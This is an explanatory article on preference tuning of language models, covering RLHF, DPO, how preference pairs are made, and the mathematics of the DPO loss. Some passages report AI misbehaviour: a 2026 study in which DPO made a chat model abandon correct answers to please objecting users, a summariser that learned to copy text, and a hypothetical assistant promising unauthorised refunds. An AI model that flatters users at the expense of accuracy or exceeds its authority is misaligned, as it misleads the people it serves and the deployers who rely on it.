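# Preference tuning of language models, and its use for tone, brand safety and toxicity reduction

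## What preference tuning is

Preference tuning trains a language model on comparisons between answers. Each training example contains a prompt, two answers, and a record of which answer a judge preferred. Training makes answers like the preferred one more likely relative to answers like the other. Developers usually apply it after the model has learned to write by training on a very large body of text and to follow instructions by training on worked examples. Its uses include adjusting how chat assistants speak and making offensive or embarrassing output rarer.

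Suppose a customer asks a shop's assistant whether they can return a jacket they bought five weeks ago, and the shop takes returns for 30 days. The assistant could answer "No. Returns close after 30 days." or "I'm sorry, but returns close after 30 days, so we can't take the jacket back." Both answers apply the policy correctly, but the shop's manager prefers the second.

If the developer gave the model only the second answer as an example to imitate, training would raise the probability of everything in it, including the number and the word "jacket", without marking the apology as the important part. Training would also not penalize the curt answer, which shares five of its six words with the courteous one and might well become more likely too. A comparison holds the fact constant, so the manager's judgment is mostly about manner. But the courteous answer is also longer, and a single pair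 cannot show whether the manager liked the apology or the length. Distinguishing the two takes many pairs in which the more courteous answer is not the longer one.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes two general problems with training by imitation. The objective does not distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from unimportant ones, such as picking the wrong synonym. It also pushes the model to reproduce all the examples, including the poor ones. Comparisons also have a practical advantage, because people can often say which of two answers is better when they could not easily write a good one themselves.

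### The basic terms

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The text it produces to answer or continue a prompt is called a completion. The probability of a completion is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens, so the model assigns a probability to every possible completion of a prompt. Researchers call a model viewed this way a policy, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and reward.

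Here is the arithmetic for a completion of three tokens, "Happy to help", with invented numbers:

| Token | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Happy | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| to | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| help | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Whole completion (product) | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Log-probability (sum of the logs) | −2.41 | −1.71 |

The last row is included because multiplying many probabilities together gives a very small number. A reply of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.5, has a probability that begins with sixty zeros after the decimal point. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of manageable numbers. A log-probability is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more likely the completion.

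The "before" column gives the probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before preference tuning. A completion's log-ratio is the log of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. In the table the probability has doubled, so the log-ratio is about 0.7. It would be negative if the completion had become less likely. Averaging the log-ratios of many completions drawn from the tuned policy gives the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy as a whole has moved and is zero if nothing has changed. Most methods include a setting, beta (β), that controls how strongly training holds the policy near the reference model, with higher values keeping it closer.

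Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the imitation described above, is further training that raises the log-probability of example completions. A preference pair is a prompt with two completions, one preferred over the other, such as the jacket question and its two answers.

### The boundary of the family

Post-training is everything done to a model after its initial training on web text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the question-and-answer format and basic instruction following. Preference fine-tuning adjusts the model's style and fits it to human preferences that are hard to measure. Reinforcement fine-tuning improves performance in domains where a program can verify the answer, such as mathematics.

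Preference tuning differs from SFT and from training with a checking program because its signal is relative. A preference pair shows only that one completion was preferred to another, and both may be good or both bad. An SFT example gives the model a single text to imitate. A checking program judges each answer separately, so one that checked the two jacket answers against the shop's returns policy would pass both.

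Two preference-tuning methods recur throughout the literature. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first fits a reward model to human comparisons, so that it gives any completion a single score, and then trains the policy to produce completions that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, with one loss function and no separate reward model. RLHF is easy to confuse with reinforcement fine-tuning, which also uses reinforcement learning. Lambert counts RLHF as a subset of preference fine-tuning because its reward comes from comparisons. He also notes that for a while after ChatGPT's release, people used "RLHF" to mean all of post-training, so the term may have that broader meaning in older texts.

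OpenAI and Microsoft, which both sell tuning as a service, give similar advice on when to use direct preference optimization (DPO). In a guide for developers, OpenAI recommends DPO for subjective preferences such as tone and politeness, and reinforcement fine-tuning for tasks with measurable feedback. It advises against using DPO to teach a model a completely new task. Microsoft recommends DPO where there is no clear-cut correct answer and where tone or style matters. These are vendors' recommendations, not experimental findings, but they are consistent with how DPO works, since it trains a model on which of two responses is preferred.

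### A short history

Modern work on preference tuning began with simulated robots and Atari games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train systems towards goals that people can recognise but cannot demonstrate or write down as a formula. A person watched two clips of the system's behaviour, each a second or two long, and chose the better one. A neural network learned to predict these choices by scoring the clips and using the Bradley–Terry model, which converts the difference between two scores into the probability that one clip is preferred. A reinforcement learning algorithm then trained the system to raise its predicted score. A simulated hopping robot learned to do repeated backflips and land upright from 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour.

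Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons over numerical scores because people made comparisons more consistently. In their experiments, predicting comparisons worked much better than predicting scores on the robotics tasks, but neither had a consistent advantage on the Atari games.

Two years later, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied preference tuning to language, starting with style. The model was OpenAI's GPT-2, with 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and it continued short excerpts from books for 24 tokens each. One version was tuned to continue with positive sentiment, another with vivid physical description. Hired labelers picked the best of four continuations. They preferred a model tuned on 5,000 such choices to the original 88% of the time for sentiment and 86% for description. Using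 20,000 choices improved the results very little. The 5,000-choice model still won 48% of direct comparisons with the 20,000-choice model on sentiment and 47% on description.

Labelers judged only style, and the experimenters relied on a penalty on KL divergence to keep the text coherent and on topic. This division matters for any use of preference tuning on tone, because a model trained only for positive sentiment would start producing incoherent or off-topic text.

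Those percentages show only that the model fitted these labelers' taste, because the judges came from the same labeling company that supplied the training choices. Ziegler and colleagues warned that this taste might not match what the researchers cared about. On sentiment, the researchers chose the same one of four options as the labelers only 38% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing. This mismatch hurt the results on a second task, summarising articles and Reddit posts. The labelers had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and after 60,000 comparisons the model mostly copied whole sentences from its source.

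OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), a blog post on the same project, describes a coding error that reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. Labelers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so overnight the model learned to write nothing else, and did so fluently. The procedure that trains a model to avoid a kind of text will train it to produce that text just as efficiently if the labels are reversed.

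For OpenAI's next attempt at summarisation, Stiennon and colleagues put more work into the labels. They trained their labelers closely, sent them comparisons in large batches, and got them to agree with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%). They released a dataset of 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Summaries from a model with 1.3 billion parameters, tuned on human feedback, were preferred to the posters' own summaries in 61% of comparisons. For a model ten times larger, trained only by imitation, the figure was 43%. Part of the advantage came from the tuned models writing longer summaries. After correcting for length, the feedback models' scores fell by about five percentage points, and the largest model's summaries were still preferred to the human ones roughly 65% of the time.

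*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method from single tasks to a wide range of instructions. Ouyang and colleagues first trained their InstructGPT models with SFT on written demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. They then trained a reward model on labelers' rankings of outputs for 33,000 prompts, and used reinforcement learning to train the InstructGPT models against it. Labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. These results reflect the whole training process, including the demonstrations, so they do not isolate the effect of the rankings. The paper also reported that InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful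 text, but did not improve significantly on two tests of social bias. It acknowledged that the preferences used in training were those of some 40 contractors and the researchers who instructed them.

ChatGPT followed later that year, and OpenAI said it had used the same methods with slight differences in data collection. But RLHF took a lot of compute and was awkward to run, because it required training several models and sampling fresh text throughout. In *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed that the same objective can be optimized with a simple classification loss on the preference pairs. In their experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled sentiment better than the standard form of RLHF and matched or exceeded it on summaries and single-turn dialogue. Lambert, who worked on several of the open models that adopted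 DPO, recalls that no influential model used it until the autumn of 2023, when developers found that it needed a lower learning rate, meaning smaller training steps.

### Current use

DPO is now a routine stage in building a model. *Jais 2* (2026), the technical report on a family of Arabic-centred models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence and the companies Inception and Cerebras, describes one such stage. The developers assembled more than 200,000 preference pairs covering general conversation, Arabic, mathematics and instruction following. They started from public preference collections, rewrote the prompts, and had their own model answer them. A model the report calls a "frontier LLM", apparently another company's, then criticised each answer and supplied a preferred one. After a search over settings, the developers trained with β at 0.1.

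The report gives little evidence that DPO improved the model. It credits DPO with better instruction following in English and Arabic and a higher win rate on a set of chat questions, but gives no before-and-after figures. Its introduction also names a second alignment method, a reinforcement learning algorithm called group relative policy optimization, but the section on preference alignment does not describe it. The report does show that DPO is still used for new models in 2026, with a model doing work that Ziegler's labelers did by hand.

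Support for businesses that want to tune another company's model varies by provider. Microsoft (2026) published a guide to DPO on its Foundry platform in February, but OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning platform, according to its *Direct preference optimization* page. New users can no longer join, and eligible existing customers can start training jobs only until January 6, 2027.

### Tone, toxicity and brand safety

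Reported uses of preference tuning include shaping an assistant's conversational tone, protecting the brand of the company that deploys it, and reducing toxicity. All three affect how the assistant comes across to the public, and the same training method can serve them all, but they are different goals. Product pages tend to group them under words like "alignment" or "safety".

Tone is how an assistant says something. The two jacket answers differ mainly in tone, and an organisation that wants the courteous tone in every conversation is asking for a brand voice. Toxicity is abusive content, such as insults, threats, slurs or contempt for a group. The curt answer is not toxic, but even a warm, politely worded apology would be if it added that people from the customer's country always try to cheat on returns.

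Brand safety concerns the risk that an assistant will say something that embarrasses the organisation deploying it or leaves that organisation liable. Toxic output is nearly always a brand-safety failure, but many brand-safety failures contain no abuse. For example, a shop's assistant might reply, "Of course! I've approved a full refund," when the shop's policy forbids one. The tone would be charming and a toxicity classifier would flag nothing, but the promise would be on record. Even a thousand preference pairs that favour courteous answers over curt ones would contain no evidence about unauthorised refunds. What counts as a failure also depends on the deployer, since a joke that suits a comedy app may be a serious problem for a bank.

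## Where the preferences come from

A preference pair can teach a model only what the judge's verdict captured. Verdicts come in several forms, and each leaves something out.

| Signal | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Human comparison | Which of two completions a person chose | How much better it was, and why |
| Comparison by an AI judge | Which of two completions another language model chose | Whether people would have chosen the same one |
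| Thumbs up or down | One user's verdict on one completion | A second completion to compare it with |
| Ranking | The order of three or more completions | The distances between them |
| Tie | That a judge could not separate two completions | Whether both were good or both bad |
| Classifier score | A number for each completion, and so the gap between any two | Everything the classifier does not measure |

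Human comparisons are noisy even when researchers train the labelers closely, as Stiennon and colleagues did. AI judges cost less and are more consistent, but they have biases. Song (2026), in the survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, reports that judges favour text from their own model family, longer answers, and whichever answer comes first. Developers can swap the order of the answers and use a judge from another family. Length bias is harder to correct when tuning for tone, because courteous answers are usually longer than curt ones.

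Users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to single completions during ordinary use. A thumbs-down on "No. Returns close after 30 days." may mean that the customer disliked the tone or the policy. DPO trains on pairs of completions, so it cannot use these ratings directly, although some other loss functions can.

### From choices to rewards

Most preference-tuning methods interpret choices through the Bradley–Terry model. It assigns each completion a hidden number, its reward, and assumes that the chance of a judge preferring A to B depends only on the gap between their rewards:

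P(A preferred to B) = σ(reward of A − reward of B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A reward gap of 0 gives a 50% chance that a person prefers the first completion to the second, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, a gap of 2 about 88% and a gap of 3 about 95%. Fitting reverses this calculation. If 73 of 100 people choose the courteous jacket answer, the best estimate of the gap is about 1. Adding 10 to both rewards changes nothing, so a high reward means only that people are likely to prefer that completion to the ones it is compared with.

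The same rewards can give the probability of a ranking. The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices, first the best of all the completions, then the best of those left. For three completions with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the probability of choosing the first is about 67%, and the probability of then choosing the second is about 73%. Multiplying these gives about a 49% chance of ranking them in that order.

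A single reward per completion forces all the comparisons into one order, but real preferences may not fit one. Suppose three judges rank replies A, B and C from best to worst. One ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and another C, A, B. Two judges prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of rewards can reproduce this cycle. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three replies the same reward and predicts an even split for comparisons that went two to one. According to the statistical review *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), one person can also produce a cycle when different aspects of the options decide different comparisons.

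The evidence that cycles matter in practice is uneven. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) constructed cycles from UltraFeedback, a public collection of AI-rated completions, by using honesty to decide one comparison and helpfulness the next. Such data can test whether a method copes with cycles, but not how often judges produce them. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) examined choices made by language models. If a judge favours A over B and B over C, Bradley–Terry requires it to favour A over C at least as strongly as in either of those comparisons. Every combination of model and dataset violated this rule by more than random noise could explain. One dataset, Moral Machine, consists of moral dilemmas, so the result may not carry over to judgments of tone. Still, a developer who relies on an AI judge may be fitting a single scale to preferences that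 a single scale cannot represent accurately.

The General Preference Model, discussed in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), replaces the single reward with several numbers for each completion. Its score for completion A against completion B is the negative of its score for B against A. The comparisons don't have to fit a single ranking, so A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A.

### When annotators disagree

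For toxicity, disagreement between people is probably a bigger problem than cycles. Suppose a user tells a joke at the expense of some group, and the assistant could play along, change the subject or object. Half the annotators find the joke harmless and rank the replies in that order. The other half find it toxic and rank them in reverse. Every pairwise comparison then splits 50:50, as it would if the annotators had chosen at random, and Bradley–Terry gives all three replies the same reward. Pooling the pairs loses information that a company worried about its brand would want, namely that no annotator ranked changing the subject last.

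Raheja and Pochhi (2026) report a general version of this problem in the survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*. When annotators differ in their tastes, pairwise choices alone cannot identify the different types of annotator, and researchers need rankings of three or more completions. A toxicity score can be ambiguous in the same way. A score of 0.5 might mean that everyone finds the text borderline, or that half its readers find it abusive and half find it harmless.

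People often disagree even about qualities simpler than toxicity. Ziegler and colleagues, for example, often differed from their own labelers over which text was the most positive. Disagreement over toxicity could be more or less common, but either way, a developer who keeps only the majority's choice trains the model on the majority's threshold for offence.

### Near-ties and clear wins

Ordinary DPO cannot record a tie, so developers tend to discard close pairs. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* that Llama 3's developers did this, and that Qwen2's developers paired only the most and least preferred of several responses.

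Chen and colleagues tried to use the close pairs instead. They replaced Bradley–Terry with two models that give a tie its own probability. In the Rao–Kupper model, a judge declares a tie when the difference is too small to perceive. At the setting Chen and colleagues chose, two equal completions tie half the time. If one completion's reward is higher by 1, it wins about 48% of comparisons, loses 11% and ties the rest. The Davidson model uses a different formula but treats wins and ties much as Rao–Kupper does.

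The translation experiments used 32 sampled translations of each sentence, scored automatically. The best and worst formed a clear pair, and the two closest in score formed a tied pair. Another experiment covered summarisation. Adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO made the results worse, though it kept the policy closer to the reference model. Tie-aware versions of DPO also kept the policy closer, but without making the results worse. A model trained only on clear pairs was nearly certain that one of two equally good translations was better. An automatic score picked the tied pairs for translation and a DPO-trained model picked them for summarisation, so no person had judged any of them to be ties.

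Ties are one end of a range. At the other end are pairs in which one completion is harmless and the other is abusive, and ordinary DPO treats these no differently from pairs that barely differ. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, use the size of the difference. DPO takes β times a completion's log-ratio as its reward, and its loss for a pair is −log σ(reward gap). Amini and colleagues subtract an offset from the gap:

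loss = −log σ(reward gap − offset), where offset = log(preferred score − dispreferred score)

They describe the offset as a lead that the preferred completion must reach. The logarithm complicates this description. If scores run from 0 to 1, their difference is at most 1, and its logarithm is zero or negative. No pair then has to reach a positive lead. Instead, close pairs count for less. The strength of the update on a pair is proportional to σ(offset − reward gap), and the reward gap is zero when training starts, which gives these starting weights:

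| Difference in score | Offset | Starting weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.11 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | −2.30 | 0.09 |
| Any (ordinary DPO) | 0 | 0.50 |

For their toxicity experiment, Amini and colleagues used GPT-Neo, an open model with 2.7 billion parameters. They took 10,000 prompts with toxicity scores above 0.3 from RealToxicityPrompts, a public set of text openings. The model generated completions, and scores from a hate-speech classifier determined which was preferred and by how much. They then trained models at six values of β and compared each model's toxicity with how far it had moved from the reference model.

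With 8,000 or 9,000 training examples, ordinary DPO barely reduced toxicity, while the offset version cut it almost by half and produced all the best trade-offs between low toxicity and low KL divergence. With 10,000 examples, DPO nearly caught up, and the offset version's share of the best trade-offs fell to 57%. Such a large change from 1,000 more examples is odd and suggests that the comparison is sensitive to small changes in the set-up. A classifier also measured the outcome, so the experiment does not establish that people would find the text less offensive.

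The advantage was smaller when the scores came from people. Amini and colleagues repeated the comparison on Reddit summaries that people had rated on a seven-point scale, with GPT-4 as the judge. The offset version beat ordinary DPO in 48% to 62% of comparisons on 100 test prompts, across five levels of sampling randomness.

### How developers manufacture pairs

Most developers create their own preference pairs, usually by sampling several completions for each prompt and ranking them. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) describes how the developers of Tülu 3, an openly documented family of models, did this. They started with 271,000 prompts and collected responses from strong models. GPT-4o then scored the responses, at a cost of about $10,000. The highest-scoring response to each prompt became the preferred completion, and a lower-scoring one became the rejected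 completion.

Another method is to rewrite a bad answer, as the Jais 2 developers did with the help of another model. Song describes Constitutional AI as using a loop of criticism and revision guided by written principles. Rewriting suits work on tone because it can change the manner of an answer while keeping the facts constant. But every preferred completion then comes from the same editor, so the pairs will also favour any habits that editor has, such as using exclamation marks.

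A developer can also ask one model to answer the same prompt in opposite styles, for example once as a courteous shop assistant and once as a brusque one. No judge is needed, because the instruction determines which response is labelled as preferred. Using the same model for both responses removes some accidental differences between them, but the contrast in style may be exaggerated, and the courteous response will still tend to be longer.

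### Learning from two weak completions

Geng and colleagues argue that a model can learn from the difference between a preferred completion and a rejected one even when both are worse than what it can already write. They call this the delta learning hypothesis.

In one study, researchers removed from UltraFeedback every response by a model about as strong as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or stronger, then trained two Llama models on the rest. Training the larger model to imitate the preferred responses lowered its average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1. DPO on the same pairs raised it slightly, from 63.9 to 64.5.

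A second experiment counted bold section headings. The 3-billion-parameter Llama model normally wrote 5.9 per response. Training it to imitate responses with three headings reduced the number to 4.4. Training it with DPO to prefer three headings over two raised the number to 81.1, and the model began to turn almost every word into a heading. It had learned to write more headings, with no indication of where to stop. When the researchers reversed the pairs, the number fell to 1.1, and when both responses in each pair had three headings, it hardly changed.

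Geng and colleagues started their main test from the instruction-tuned version of Tülu 3, which has 8 billion parameters and averaged 57.2 on eleven benchmarks. They kept the original prompts but dropped the strong models and the judge. A small model wrote every preferred completion, and an even smaller one from the same family wrote every dispreferred one.

| Preferred over dispreferred | Preferred model's own average | Tülu's average after DPO |
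|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | Several strong models | 63.0 |

The pairs in the third row worked as well as data that required models of around 70 billion parameters and a GPT-4o judge, though their preferred completions came from a model that scored about the same as Tülu. The first row is more striking evidence for the hypothesis, because Tülu improved by learning from a model that scored 11.4 points lower.

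Geng and colleagues also proved a version of the hypothesis for a simple linear classifier. Each teacher's labels push the student partly towards the truth and partly towards the teacher's own errors. Subtracting the weaker teacher's push from the stronger one's leaves a net push towards the truth, however poor both teachers are, plus some error. In a model with many parameters, that error rarely lines up with the student's existing mistakes, so a student trained for the right length of time usually improves. The proof does not cover language models, but it makes the idea seem less paradoxical.

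*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a later family of open models, describes a large-scale use of the method. For the reasoning version, the developers paired answers from Qwen3 32B with answers from Qwen3 0.6B on 200,000 prompts, because there were few open reasoning models from which to build a diverse pool. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter development model, DPO raised the average score from 70.3 to 72.9, while imitating the preferred answers lowered it to 64.5. Most of the gain was in mathematics and coding, and one measure of instruction following fell from 79.7 to 75.2.

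This result supports the idea that training on the contrast between two completions can help even when imitating the better one does harm. It doesn't show that weak completions can teach a stronger model, because Qwen3 32B averaged 83.2, well above the student. For the ordinary chat version, the developers combined 125,000 pairs of this kind with 125,000 pairs that a GPT model had judged and 10,000 longer conversations.

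### Does the preferred completion have to be good?

The preferred completion in a pair does not have to be better than what the model being trained (the student) already writes. Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets from pairs of Qwen models and found that once the preferred completions reached roughly the student's level, making them better added little. The difference in quality within the pair mattered more. Gains grew as this difference increased to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Training the student to prefer a 72-billion-parameter model's answers to those of a 32- or 14-billion-parameter model even made the student worse. During that training the probabilities of both completions fell, and the researchers suspect that the student was unlearning good behaviour.

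The two answers in a pair must differ in the right way, which is hard to guarantee when every pair comes from the same two models. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) shows why. Suppose the larger model, whose answers are the preferred ones, uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the smaller model in 30%. Someone looking only for bullet points would then guess the preferred answer correctly 75% of the time, and collecting more pairs from the same two models would not reduce that figure. In the actual data, Qwen3 4B wrote a longer answer than Qwen3 0.6B in 82% of pairs, whereas the preferred answer was longer in 55% of pairs in a dataset drawn from many models. For one pair of models, a classifier that saw only formatting could perfectly separate preferred from dispreferred answers to school mathematics problems.

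Curci and colleagues also found that training on such pairs worked badly. The original judged dataset raised a small Olmo 2 model's average on four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while versions built from single pairs of models lowered it by 0.1 on average. Drawing completions from nine models without a judge helped three of the four students tested, but the results stayed well below those from judged data. These findings conflict with those of Geng and colleagues, who had matched the results of the judged data on a larger Olmo 2 model using pairs from only two small Qwen models. The two studies used different students and mostly different generators, and Curci and colleagues did not test whether removing the stylistic differences restored performance. Two models can therefore be enough in some settings, but a developer should not count on it.

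Unwanted differences can also be impossible to see in any single pair. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. They asked the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 chat model 1,000 factual questions that it could answer correctly, then objected to its answers in eleven ways. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% of the time afterwards.

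Yet the researchers found no pair in the training data that rewarded this behaviour. The models that had written the pairs did differ in it, and Qwen3 32B gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B. Training only on pairs from these two models produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, and reversing the labels lowered it to 0.6%. Removing the 60,000 most suspicious examples did not help. Pairs that a GPT model had chosen from a larger pool raised sycophancy much less.

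For a shop that wants a courteous assistant, these results imply that how closely the two answers match matters more than how well they are written. An answer with a plain apology can teach courtesy if it is paired with the same answer without the apology. If a more agreeable model wrote all the courteous answers, the assistant may also learn to agree with customers who are wrong about the returns policy. The bold-heading experiment suggests that pairs favouring slightly more warmth could also produce an assistant that gushes.

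Toxicity is harder to capture in comparisons because the developer usually wants completions to meet a minimum standard as well as to improve. If both completions insult the user, a judge can prefer the milder insult, and that preference will correctly favor less toxicity. But the comparison can't record that both completions were unacceptable. A thumbs-down on each would record that, but not which insult was milder.

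## How comparisons change the model: reward models and DPO

RLHF and DPO optimize the same objective. RLHF trains a reward model and then uses reinforcement learning, while DPO minimizes a loss derived from the objective in a few lines of algebra.

### The two-stage route

Developers usually build a reward model from the SFT model. They replace the final layer, which outputs a probability for every possible next token, with one that outputs a single number for the whole completion. Training then minimises this loss over the preference pairs:

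loss = −log σ(reward of preferred − reward of dispreferred)

The σ term is the Bradley–Terry probability of the judge's choice, so the loss is low when the reward model predicts that choice. The loss is 0.13 if the preferred completion scores 2 points higher than the other, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower.

The finished reward model can score completions that no judge has seen. The second stage uses it to train the policy, with the aim of maximising:

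expected reward − β × KL divergence from the reference model

The expected reward is the average score of the completions that the policy writes. The KL term penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from giving the same high-scoring answer every time.

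An ordinary loss changes smoothly with the model's parameters, but sampled text changes in whole tokens, so developers use reinforcement learning, usually an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). The policy generates completions for a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores them. Training applies the KL penalty by subtracting β times each completion's log-ratio from its score. Another network, the value model, predicts the score the policy would normally get. PPO raises the probability of a completion's tokens when its score is above the prediction and lowers it when the score is below. PPO also limits the size of each update, so that one lucky batch cannot change the policy much.

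PPO takes a lot of memory. *PILAF* (2025), a paper on choosing which completions to compare, notes that it needs four models in memory: the policy, the reward model, the reference model and the value model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) lists several newer algorithms that don't need the value model, including group relative policy optimization, the method named in the Jais 2 report.

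### The policy that training aims for

The objective has an exact solution. For a prompt x and a completion y, the best policy π* is:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π_ref is the reference model and r is the reward. A completion's probability under π* is its probability under π_ref times exp(r/β), divided by Z, the sum of these products over all completions, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

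Suppose the shop's assistant can give only three replies to the customer with the jacket: the curt one, the polite one and a rude one ("Can't you read? 30 days."). The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their rewards are 0, 1 and −2. At β = 1, multiplying each probability by exp(reward/β) gives 0.600, 0.815 and 0.014. Dividing each of these by their sum, 1.429, gives the β = 1 column below.

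| Reply | Reward | Reference model | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curt | 0 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Polite | 1 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| Rude | −2 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

The best policy still sometimes gives replies with lower rewards. At β = 1, a policy that was always polite would get a reward of 1 but a KL penalty of 1.20, for a total of −0.20. The unchanged reference model would score 0.10, and the policy in the table scores 0.36. The rude reply becomes rare but remains possible. At β = 2, the curt reply is still the most likely, even though the polite reply has a higher reward, because the reference model was much more likely to give the curt one.

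The proof that this solution is the best one takes four steps:

1. The objective is the average, over the policy's own completions, of r − β log(π/π_ref).
2. Dividing by −β turns the problem into minimising the average of log(π/π_ref) − r/β, which equals the average of log[π / (π_ref · exp(r/β))].
3. The denominator π_ref · exp(r/β) is Z times π*, so the quantity to minimise is the average of log(π/π*), minus log Z.
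4. The average of log(π/π*) is the KL divergence of π from π*. It is never negative, and it is zero only when π and π* are identical. Since Z does not depend on π, the minimum is at π = π*.

Developers cannot compute π* directly for a real language model, because Z is a sum over every possible completion. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible completions of 20 tokens. PPO avoids the sum by improving the policy gradually from samples.

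### Deriving DPO

DPO avoids the sum in a different way. Rafailov and colleagues begin by solving the formula for the reward. Taking logarithms of both sides gives:

log π*(y|x) = log π_ref(y|x) + r(x,y)/β − log Z(x)

Rearranging gives:

r(x,y) = β log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

A completion's reward is therefore β times its log-ratio under the best policy, plus β log Z, which is hard to compute. In the jacket example at β = 1, the polite reply's log-ratio is log(0.571/0.3), or 0.643, and log Z is 0.357. They add up to 1, the reward the example started with.

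Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards. For completions A and B:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

= σ(β × log-ratio of A + β log Z − β × log-ratio of B − β log Z)

= σ(β × log-ratio of A − β × log-ratio of B)

The two Z terms cancel because A and B answer the same prompt, and Z depends on the prompt but not the completion. This is also why DPO needs pairs, since a thumbs-up on a single completion would leave Z in the formula.

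The last line gives the probability of a human choice in terms of the best policy, which is still unknown. DPO puts the policy it is training in that place and adjusts it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible:

loss = −log σ(β × log-ratio of preferred − β × log-ratio of dispreferred)

This is the reward model's loss with β times the log-ratio in place of the reward. Researchers call that quantity the implicit reward, and they call the difference between the two completions' implicit rewards the margin. DPO in effect fits a reward model, but the reward model and the policy are the same network. Training needs only the log-probabilities of the two completions under the policy and the reference model, so it requires no sampling or value model.

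### What one pair does

The gradient of the loss shows how a pair changes the model. Each training step moves the parameters in this direction:

β × σ(−margin) × [direction that raises log π(preferred) − direction that raises log π(dispreferred)]

The bracket raises the likelihood of the preferred completion and lowers that of the dispreferred one. The middle factor, σ(−margin), is a weight between 0 and 1. It is above 0.5 when the implicit rewards put the pair in the wrong order and shrinks towards zero as the preferred completion's lead grows, so training concentrates on pairs that the policy still ranks incorrectly. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without the weight could cause the model's text to degenerate.

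The table shows an example pair with β = 0.1. The reference model gives the preferred completion a log-probability of −40 and the dispreferred one −38. The first row shows the start of training, when the policy and the reference model are identical. The other rows show three states the policy might reach.

| Policy's log-probabilities (preferred, dispreferred) | Log-ratios | Margin | Loss | Weight |
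|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40, −38 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| −39.5, −38.5 | 0.5, −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.644 | 0.48 |
| −38, −46 | 2, −8 | 1.0 | 0.313 | 0.27 |
| −44, −32 | −4, 6 | −1.0 | 1.313 | 0.73 |

Every pair starts with a loss of 0.693, the logarithm of 2, whatever the value of β. In the third row, the preferred completion has gained 2 and the other has lost 8, so the difference is 10. Multiplying it by β, which is 0.1, gives a margin of 1. In the fourth row, training has gone wrong, and the pair gets almost three times as much weight as in the third.

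In the second row, the loss has fallen, yet the dispreferred completion is still e times (about 2.7 times) as likely as the preferred one. This is because DPO rewards improvement over the reference model, and under the reference model the dispreferred completion was more than seven times as likely. The loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios, so it can also fall while the preferred completion becomes less likely.

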